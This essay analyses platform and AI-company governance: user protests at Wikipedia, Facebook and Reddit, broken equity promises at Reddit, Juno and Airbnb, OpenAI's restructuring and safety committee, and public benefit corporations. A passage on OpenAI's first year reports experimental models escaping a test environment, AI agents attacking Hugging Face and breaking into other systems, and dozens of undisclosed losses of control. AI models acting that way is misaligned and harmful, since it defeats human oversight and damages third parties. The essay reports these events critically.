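Steinsson's argument resembles the one about developers and reputation, that a platform with 1,000 apps has less to lose by driving away newcomers than one with 10. He tests it on four platforms, using news reports, archived pages and, for Facebook, internal messages made public in court.

Wikipedia fits the theory best. In February 2002 an editor of the Spanish edition, worried that co-founder Jimmy Wales would allow advertising, copied the encyclopedia and persuaded the core editors to join him. Six months later the copy had about six times as many entries as Spanish Wikipedia. Wales gave in, ruled out advertisements and moved the site from a .com address to .org. In 2003 he set up an Arbitration Committee to settle disputes between editors, and in 2009 the committee ruled that he had broken Wikipedia's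 policy by blocking a popular administrator. In 2010 he deleted sexual images without waiting for the editors to discuss them. About 75% of voters then wanted to strip him of his powers, and he gave up nearly all the powers he had left.

Wales suffered that last defeat in 2010, although Steinsson describes Wikipedia as already large and stable in 2006, when conservative users set up two rival encyclopedias and failed to draw away its main editors. If size alone weakened users, Wales should have been safer in 2010 than in 2002. He lost because experienced editors could use an existing committee and voting procedure. Wikipedia is also a nonprofit, so no shareholders could have gained from overruling the editors, and the theory offers no easy way to separate that advantage from the effect of early institutions.

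On Facebook, the threat of competition seems to have mattered more than size. More than 700,000 people joined protest groups against the news feed in 2006, and Zuckerberg promised better privacy controls. In 2007 users forced the company to withdraw a feature that showed their online purchases to friends. By mid-2011 its main rival, Myspace, was collapsing, and Facebook began to stop letting people remove their names from photos. Then it learned that Google was about to launch a social network, Google+, and shelved the plan. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote, "For the first time, we have real competition and consumers have real choice." Early in 2012 Facebook's research showed that Google+ was no longer a serious competitor, and in December it abolished the votes.

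The timing doesn't prove that the research led to the abolition. But Facebook had hundreds of millions of users when it backed down over the photos, so even a large platform can yield if its users have an alternative. The votes also show that giving users a right early isn't enough. Facebook introduced them while it was still competing with Myspace, but they failed because the threshold required tens of millions of people to vote, whereas Wikipedia's rules let a few hundred committed people act. Steinsson thinks Facebook used the votes mainly to find out what would anger users before it was too late.

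Digg, a site where users voted on links, lost its users to Reddit in 2010 after a redesign that gave publishers more prominence. Its top users had tested the new version and told the company they disliked it. Steinsson presents this as a case in which users could leave, because Reddit offered much the same service. Digg's neglect of its users can't have caused all of the decline, though, which weakens the example. By his figures, Reddit had already overtaken Digg by May 2010, with 9.2 million monthly visitors to Digg's 7.3 million, and the redesign came out that August.

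Reddit's moderators can close their own forums, which gives them lasting leverage over the company. They did so in 2015 after Reddit fired Victoria Taylor, a popular employee, and the chief executive, Ellen Pao, apologized and resigned. A larger protest in 2023 over Reddit's API prices failed. Reddit had grown in the meantime, which fits the theory, but the demands were also different. Replacing a chief executive costs a company less than giving up a source of revenue shortly before it sells shares to the public. Steve Huffman, Pao's successor, called the moderators "landed gentry" and said most users didn't care about the prices. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but rules that let a small group act quickly also let it act against everyone else's wishes.

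Four platforms are too few to show how often users lose power in this way, and Steinsson says his theory describes what is likely to happen. He limits it to platforms whose users supply the content for free, and leaves open whether it applies to platforms that people use to earn money, as drivers and hosts do.

### Reddit's shares for users

Shares are harder for a company to take back than votes, but Reddit's users never received the shares they were promised. In September 2014 the company raised $50 million from investors including Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up program Y Combinator. In his blog post *reddit*, Altman wrote that it had always bothered him that users created so much of the site's value but owned none of it. He said the investors would therefore give 10% of their shares in that round to the community.

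Reddit's users were offered a tenth of a $50 million investment. That is $5 million, or about 1% of a company reportedly worth $500 million. Many people, including Primack (2015) in *Ex-employee*, took the offer to mean 10% of Reddit. In December 2014 Reddit announced a lottery among active users for about 950,000 "Reddit Notes", according to The Next Web's *Reddit plans to give users back 10 percent of the company* (2014). If the notes had represented the whole $5 million, each would have been worth about $5.

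Six weeks later Reddit fired Ryan X. Charles, the engineer it had hired to work on cryptocurrency. Charles told Primack that the notes were "not going to happen at all" because of the legal difficulties and because the new executives weren't interested in bitcoin. Alexis Ohanian, Reddit's co-founder, replied that the company would issue them once the law and the technology had developed further, but it never did. Cryptonewz (2014) reported that Yishan Wong, chief executive when Reddit raised the money, had said the investors agreed to the gift in their investment terms. Users had not signed those terms, and they never received any shares.

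When Reddit went public in March 2024, it invited some of its top users to buy shares at $34, the same price large investors paid (Jones, 2024, *Inside the growing trend championed by Reddit*). The shares closed at about $50 on the first day, so users who bought them did well. But Altman had written about giving shares away, and these users had to have the money to buy them and take the risk.

### Juno's shares for drivers

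Juno, a ride-hailing company that started in New York in early 2016, promised drivers in writing that it was reserving half of its initial stock for them. It planned to hand out 25 million stock units a quarter so that drivers would own 50% of the company within ten years, according to MEDLab's *Juno* (2023). Juno needed drivers who already worked for Uber and Lyft, and the stock gave them a reason to switch. A recruiter told one group of drivers that they would still make money from the company after driverless cars replaced them.

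The units were restricted stock units, which would become shares only if a Juno driver worked at least 120 hours a month, or about 28 hours a week, for 24 months out of 30. Quartz's *A “driver-friendly” Uber competitor is nickel-and-diming its drivers* reported that the contract also let Juno pay cash instead of shares. Drivers would get nothing if a government body found the plan illegal.

In April 2017 Juno sold itself to Gett, an Israeli competitor, for $200 million and immediately ended the stock plan. Juno had operated for little more than a year, so no driver could have met the 24-month condition, and none had received shares. It offered drivers one-time payments instead. In emails seen by Bloomberg (2017), Juno offered between $100 for a part-time driver and $251 for someone who regularly drove more than 50 hours a week. Juno told Quartz that the payments ranged from $25 to a four-digit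 sum.

Steven Savader, who had driven for Juno from the beginning, had 6,035 units. At the 20 cents a share Juno had advertised, they would have been worth $1,207, but the company offered him $107. Under Juno's plan, 25 million units a quarter were to add up to half the company after ten years, which implies about two billion shares in total. Dividing the $200 million sale price equally among them gives 10 cents a share, or about $600 for Savader. This is a rough estimate, since investors may have had a right to be paid first and Savader's units had not yet become shares. Juno said it had used an independent valuation. Bloomberg calculated that paying $250 to each of the roughly 12,000 active drivers would have used only 1.5% of the sale price.

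Juno said that it had already been considering changing the plan after talking to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of stock sales. Gett did not want to replace the plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that drivers would get no equity in future, only rewards such as cash bonuses (*Juno, the 'anti-Uber' startup, sells to Gett for $200 million*, 2017). In June 2017 three drivers sued Juno, its founder Talmon Marco and Gett on behalf of the other drivers. In their complaint, *Razzak et al v. Juno USA*, they called the companies' conduct unfair and deceptive.

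The shares might not have made drivers rich even if Juno had kept its promise. Gett closed Juno in November 2019, and Bloomberg Law's *Juno Files for Bankruptcy After Shutting Ride-Hailing Startup* (2019) reported that Juno listed debts of more than $100 million and assets of more than $1 million. The sale to Gett was probably the drivers' only chance to get much for their stock, and the founders could choose to sell before the drivers owned any of it.

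### Airbnb's endowment for hosts

The law was an obstacle to both plans. In the United States, a company generally has to register shares with the SEC before offering them to the public. An exemption lets private companies pay employees and some consultants in stock, but it doesn't clearly cover drivers, hosts or forum users. AI developers' equity promises could face the same problem. Airbnb asked the SEC in 2018 to widen the exemption so that it could give shares to hosts. In 2020 the SEC proposed a trial of a wider exemption for people who work through online platforms, but it never adopted the rule. Giving cash was easier. When Uber went public in 2019, it paid about $300 million in bonuses to more than 1.1 million drivers, an average of roughly $270 each, and let some of them use the money to buy shares.

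Airbnb decided to put shares into a fund for hosts instead of giving shares to individual hosts. It announced the Host Endowment in October 2020, a few weeks before it went public. Skift (2020) noted that Airbnb had angered many of its four million hosts earlier that year by refunding guests during the pandemic without asking the hosts. The endowment would start with 9.2 million shares, and Airbnb might add more, up to 2% of the company's value. Brian Chesky, the chief executive, planned to contribute over $100 million of his own stock, according to Hospitality Net's *Update on the Airbnb Host Endowment and Our Commitment to Communities*.

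The terms left Airbnb in control. The company said in *How we're giving hosts a seat at the table* that it would spend only what the fund held above $1 billion. A board of 10 to 15 hosts would advise on emergency aid, education grants or annual payments to selected hosts, but Airbnb would have "sole decision making authority". Airbnb chose the first members and let them decide how to select their successors.

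Airbnb created the shares, but at the end of 2025 neither the hosts nor an independent trustee had received any. Airbnb's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists them as a separate class, Class H, which carries no votes and converts to ordinary stock when sold to anyone outside the group. Airbnb had issued about nine million of these shares, but none were outstanding, which means that its own subsidiary still held them.

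The endowment's 9.2 million shares would be worth $1 billion at a share price of about $109. Airbnb's stock closed above $144 on its first day of trading in December 2020. In 2025 Airbnb bought back 29.7 million ordinary shares for $3.8 billion, or about $128 each. At that price the endowment was worth about $1.18 billion, nearly $180 million above the threshold. That excess would have given each of the four million hosts Airbnb had in 2020 about $45. Airbnb could reasonably have kept a reserve in case the price fell, but it had not sold any of the shares to pay for programs for hosts.

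Airbnb did better on a smaller promise it made at the same time, to give $10 million a year to nonprofits until the endowment reached $1 billion. In 2025, its Airbnb Community Fund donated nearly $10 million to more than 130 organizations, and hosts helped choose some of them. Hosts still have no right to make Airbnb spend any of the endowment on them.

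## What became of OpenAI's nonprofit charter?

OpenAI's nonprofit still chooses the directors of the business and can block the release of a dangerous model. But in October 2025 it gave up the limit on investors' profits and the rule that its mission came before profit in every decision. Its mission is to benefit all of humanity, a group even more scattered than Airbnb's hosts, but officials can act on their behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and California's supervises charitable assets held in that state. Without pressure from both attorneys general, the nonprofit would probably have lost control of OpenAI altogether.

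### Early promises

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI in late 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Donors pledged $1 billion, which Vice's *OpenAI’s Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* describes as seed funding, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million. The lab, which had nothing to sell at the time, aimed to develop AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as Kahn (2019) recalled in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*.

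In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Campaigners now call this promise "stop and assist". It was meant to prevent a late race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

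OpenAI promised to help a rival win, which few companies have done, but it would judge for itself whether the rival was close enough and shared its values, and it named nobody who could overrule that judgment. It was more careful about openness, saying in the Charter that it published most of its research but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew. Its later secrecy was therefore consistent with the Charter, but not with OpenAI's original purpose, which Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, describes as making its findings public and royalty-free.

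### The profit cap

By 2019 OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, far more than donors had given. It created a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get any returns above that.

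TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. The cap would therefore cost early investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. If the investment returned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. If it returned $900 million, an extraordinary result by normal standards, the investor would keep it all.

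OpenAI added other safeguards. Investors and employees signed documents stating, in a large purple box at the top, that the company's duty to the Charter came before their financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it would merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

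Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The promise was getting stronger at that point, since with a ninefold cap on a $10 million investment, the nonprofit would receive everything above $90 million. Early in 2023, OpenAI still defended the cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as a way to avoid the temptation to chase unlimited profit and release something catastrophic. But OpenAI had agreed to narrow the promise well before it abolished it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that doubles a cap in about four years and takes a hundredfold cap past 600-fold in ten.

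### Altman's dismissal and return

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors used its legal control over OpenAI to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no vote, and it heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

In practice that control lasted less than a week. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff, and Microsoft would have employed the people who knew how to build OpenAI's models. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

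The nonprofit could not easily withdraw from the one company that held everything it had, but the staff could take their skills elsewhere. OpenAI warned investors, in a purple box in its operating agreement, that they might lose their money because of the mission. No document, however, could oblige employees to keep working for directors they opposed.

The dismissal is weaker evidence of a conflict between mission and profit than it might seem. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review it blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the company's finances, and found that the directors had acted within their authority. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check these findings. Whatever the directors' reasons, their successors know what can happen when a board removes a popular chief executive. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter write in *AI Corporate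 Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that the episode may have made OpenAI less safe.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 investors provided OpenAI with $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company without profit caps, according to Ebrahim. On December 27 OpenAI announced a plan to do so by turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would no longer control the business and would use its wealth for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

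OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough capital without restructuring, because people investing such large sums wanted ordinary shares and a more conventional structure. Its later fundraising supports this. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, and in March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, more than 900 times what donors had given it.

But the need for capital explains the end of the cap better than it explains the plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI raised the $122 billion while the nonprofit was still appointing its directors. OpenAI might even have been able to keep a cap, since someone who invested at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion would not make ten times their money until the company was worth more than $8.5 trillion. The larger difficulty was probably that investors had different caps, which would have made the shares awkward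 to trade on a stock market.

OpenAI also assumes in its argument that it has to stay among the leaders. The Charter partly supports this, since it says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. But it also says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had already changed its plan, announcing on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this change to prompting by Bonta and Delaware's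 attorney general, Kathy Jennings.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose members included a former OpenAI employee, still objected. It argued that the directors of the business would no longer have a primary duty to advance the mission under the revised plan. The attorneys general negotiated for several more months, and the final terms met this objection only for decisions about safety and security.

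### The structure since October 2025

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns special Class N shares in the business, OpenAI Group PBC. These shares give the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains.

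The Foundation also received 26% of the ordinary shares. If it opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor for the removal to pass. The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares, so Ebrahim understates its power in taking the 26% stake to mean that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

The bigger weakness is that the two boards are almost the same, with nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serving as directors of the business. If the Foundation wanted to replace the leaders of the business for neglecting the mission, most of the people voting would be voting on themselves. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, which can help them recognize a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

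Bonta and Jennings obtained 20 concessions in return for not opposing the restructuring, by the campaigners' count. The main ones appear in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee must have an effective right of approval over the business's actions in this area. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
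- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the business but can attend all its board meetings.
- The business must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides.
- The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most new kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors.

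The scope of "safety and security" is unclear. The committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. A decision to release a model that can break into computer networks surely falls within that scope. When directors set prices or decide which laws to lobby for, they can probably balance the mission against profit. The 2019 rules put the mission first in those decisions too, so OpenAI has narrowed its promise of nonprofit control.

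The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares. OpenAI has to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control. It doesn't need his approval, but he could sue if he thought the directors had failed in their duties. In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Future shareholders may well press for ordinary voting rights.

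OpenAI has removed the profit cap. An early investor whose $10 million returns $1.5 billion now keeps all of it, not just the first $1 billion. In exchange, the Foundation got its 26% stake and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total, with everything above that going to the nonprofit.

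| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's 26% stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | $0 | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The $1 trillion is an invented figure, since OpenAI has never published the caps, and the table leaves out new shares that would shrink the Foundation's stake. But the Foundation clearly gains if OpenAI does fairly well, and loses if OpenAI becomes so rich that the caps would have limited investors' returns. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, even though the Foundation's own committee decides whether to delay releases.

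OpenAI withdrew a promise about AGI at the same time. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that the nonprofit would govern AGI technologies, and Microsoft's license excluded them. Under those terms, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the Foundation has no special right to govern it beyond appointing directors and approving safety decisions.

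### The first year under the agreement

Most of the public checking has come from people who opposed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreement clause by clause in early September. Its authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and the campaign had earlier called the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission". The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, is more critical, saying it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission before profits. Neither is neutral, but both cite documents. The September review also credits OpenAI on several points.

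| What OpenAI agreed to | Not For Private Gain's verdict, September 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove directors of the business | Compliant | The Foundation still has these powers |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Compliant | It formally requested two delays |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation; the dispute is over practice |
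| The business supplies staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Most directors of the business are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Only Altman is an employee, but others have business ties to OpenAI |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | To be determined | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 |
| The business publishes the Charter | Compliant | It is still on OpenAI's website |
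| The business reports publicly on its mission every year | To be determined | No report by early September; the first year ended in late October |
| Leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | The meetings are private |

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the Foundation appointed him "at the last minute", which is unfair, because the Foundation had seven weeks left. His appointment satisfies Delaware's summary, which requires only two directors who are not on both boards, but it may not satisfy California's agreement. That agreement says that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" referred to the directors in October 2025, one of them should have left the board of the business. The report card accepts that OpenAI met the requirement.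 Christiano adds expertise, but he and Kolter have only two of the 11 votes.

Independence is harder to judge because the agreement lets the board of the business decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment. Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. A customer or supplier isn't necessarily a bad director, but someone whose own company depends on OpenAI's products has a reason to want them released on time.

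The safety committee's record is the best evidence that nonprofit control has some effect. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony counts against the claim by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether this was before or after the restructuring. The committee consists of part-time directors. Taylor testified in the same trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" while the business "ensures safety", although the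 agreement gives the Foundation a larger role than that.

A much harder test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, and about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". When agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI was not using its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests.

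These decisions look careless, but they don't show that directors put shareholders first. The relevant clause limits what directors may consider, and a breach would be hard to detect without records of their discussions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings. If it hadn't, its right to approve safety decisions was of little use, because staff made the important ones without it. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

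Afterward, OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation, and in August it paused many training and testing tasks until they met stricter security standards. In November it began letting four outside organizations, including Apollo Research and METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These steps required money and time, so they are some evidence of commitment, but OpenAI took them after the attack had become public.

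Bonta sued the Foundation and the business on November 16, 2026. He accused them of misleading the public about safety and of endangering people by testing dangerous models without enough protection. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on the agreement his office had signed a year earlier. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

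### The mission statement and the Charter

Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, the nonprofit said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025, the mission was only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal of "safely" to the restructuring, and Ebrahim argues that the boards will be harder to hold accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

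The change matters less than this suggests. The new sentence is almost word for word the one OpenAI put in its Charter in 2018, when it was still a pure nonprofit. The Charter goes on to discuss safety at length, and the agreement with California also names safety and security. The phrase about financial return had described OpenAI poorly since 2019, when it began taking investors' money. Ebrahim is right that a shorter mission gives a court less to enforce, but the word "safely" did not stop any of OpenAI's earlier changes.

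The promise to stop and assist is in more doubt. The Charter still contains it, but Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out. In June, OpenAI (2026) described those principles as the guide to its work. Not For Private Gain had welcomed the Charter's place in the 2025 agreement as a renewed commitment. That was optimistic, because the agreement only requires OpenAI to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it "will use". Not For Private Gain itself noted that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't there.

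OpenAI may soon have to say what its promise to help a competitor means. In August 2026, Altman predicted that OpenAI would build something he considered AGI before 2027, at least for internal use. If he is right about the timing, a competitor with similar models could easily have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still reply that it expects to get there first, or that the competitor isn't careful enough to qualify for help. It has published no procedure for deciding either question. The promise is formally still in force, and OpenAI has never publicly treated it as triggered.

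### Is a benefit corporation the wrong form?

*The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper by UCLA researcher Andrew Muchin Goldblatt summarized on LexBlog, argues that OpenAI used the public benefit corporation (PBC) backward. Delaware created PBCs for ordinary businesses that want to add a public purpose, but OpenAI started with a public purpose and used the form to allow for profit. Goldblatt thinks that, as a result, three parts of the law don't work as intended.

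The first problem is the protection that PBC status gives directors. If the directors of an ordinary PBC turn down a profitable but harmful contract, the law protects them from shareholders who wanted the money. OpenAI's directors used to have to put the mission first, so the same protection now helps them if they accept the contract. The second problem is that Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Goldblatt says this exemption covers the decisions that a mission-driven company most needs to police. The third problem is that nobody can measure whether directors have properly balanced profit against a goal as broad as benefiting humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar goals from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the mission doesn't distinguish OpenAI from its competitors.

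The attorneys general partly dealt with the first and third problems by forbidding directors to consider profit in safety decisions. Goldblatt's criticism applies fully to all other decisions. A product that is safe enough to release can still concentrate wealth or power in ways the Charter warns against, and directors who approve it for profit face little legal risk.

Goldblatt also doubts that any corporate form could handle steady commercial pressure that never leads to a formal decision, or a government that insists on getting its way. His example is the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the department's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly do so. He concludes that the leaders' conviction made the difference. He may be right, but one dispute involving two companies is too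 little evidence to separate the influence of the leaders from that of the boards that chose and kept them.

He still sees some use in structure, because it can expose failures, give them consequences and let outsiders respond. OpenAI's failures have been only partly visible. The 2025 agreement entitles Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior managers, but Bonta served a subpoena in September 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

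## Can a trust or special board protect a mission from investors?

A trust or special board can stop investors from voting down a company's mission, but it can't remove the company's need for their money. Most technology companies with a public mission have neither. They rely on a private certificate, their legal form or a parent company's goodwill, and these protections failed at Etsy, xAI and DeepMind. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors, but when the company listed its shares in November 2026, its founders gained votes and the trust didn't.

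### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has allowed companies to be public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. A PBC's directors must weigh the interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors comply if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. They must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they don't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless the charter requires it.

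The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives directors room to turn down money. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's offer to buy the company, even if they thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC could have considered both the price and the buyer's suitability.

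Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. Together, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. Any large fund owns that many, but a fund that invests for profit has little reason to sue directors for giving the public too little weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it.

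Shareholders can also vote to give up public benefit corporation (PBC) status. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 a majority has been enough once the directors propose the change, unless the charter requires more. The same reform made it easier to become a PBC, and the software company Veeva Systems did so in 2021, eight years after it went public. Few other listed companies have become PBCs. Ortutay names the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade as other examples, all far smaller than Anthropic.

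### Etsy, xAI and DeepMind

People often confuse a PBC with a B Corp. A B Corp holds a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that scores companies on how they treat workers, communities and the environment. Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, earned the certificate in 2012 and kept it when it went public in 2015. B Lab also required certified companies to adopt benefit corporation status where the law offered it, and Etsy had until the end of 2017 to do so.

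Before Etsy could convert to a benefit corporation, activist investors criticized its spending. In May 2017 the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and within weeks the company had cut about a fifth of its jobs. That November his successor, Josh Silverman, announced that Etsy would not convert and would let its B Corp certification lapse. He said the process was complicated and untested for a public company. That was true, since no listed company had yet converted and Etsy would have needed two-thirds of the shareholder vote. Etsy later paid to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries, so it hadn't abandoned every social aim, but it was free to choose which ones to keep.

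Musk's AI company, xAI, began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation and dropped the status in May 2024, ten weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. One of Musk's lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025, and the change attracted no attention until that August. Musk controlled the company, so hardly anyone else had to agree to the change. A legal form that shareholders can remove protects a mission only from directors and managers, who may also be the shareholders in a private company with one dominant owner.

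DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, tried to protect its mission after the sale. Its founders spent years negotiating for a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021. Google had paid for the lab's losses, writing off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed in 2019 alone, and could reasonably object to giving up control of a lab it was still funding. The founders had already sold their shares, so they had little to bargain with except a threat to leave. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

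### Ben & Jerry's

The founders of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, had better timing. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate Ben & Jerry's board run by independent directors who would choose their own successors. The directors could overrule Unilever to protect the "social mission" and "brand integrity" of Ben & Jerry's, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. Any disputes over the next two decades stayed private.

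In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the brand would not renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Supporters of Israel boycotted the brand in response, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. In 2022, before the license ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors, who had called those sales inconsistent with the mission, went to court. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

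The agreement gave both sides a claim to the same decision. Ending a license over a political dispute is clearly a matter of social mission, but licensing is also part of running a business. The independent directors could announce a policy, but Unilever controlled the means of carrying it out.

### Can guardians do too much?

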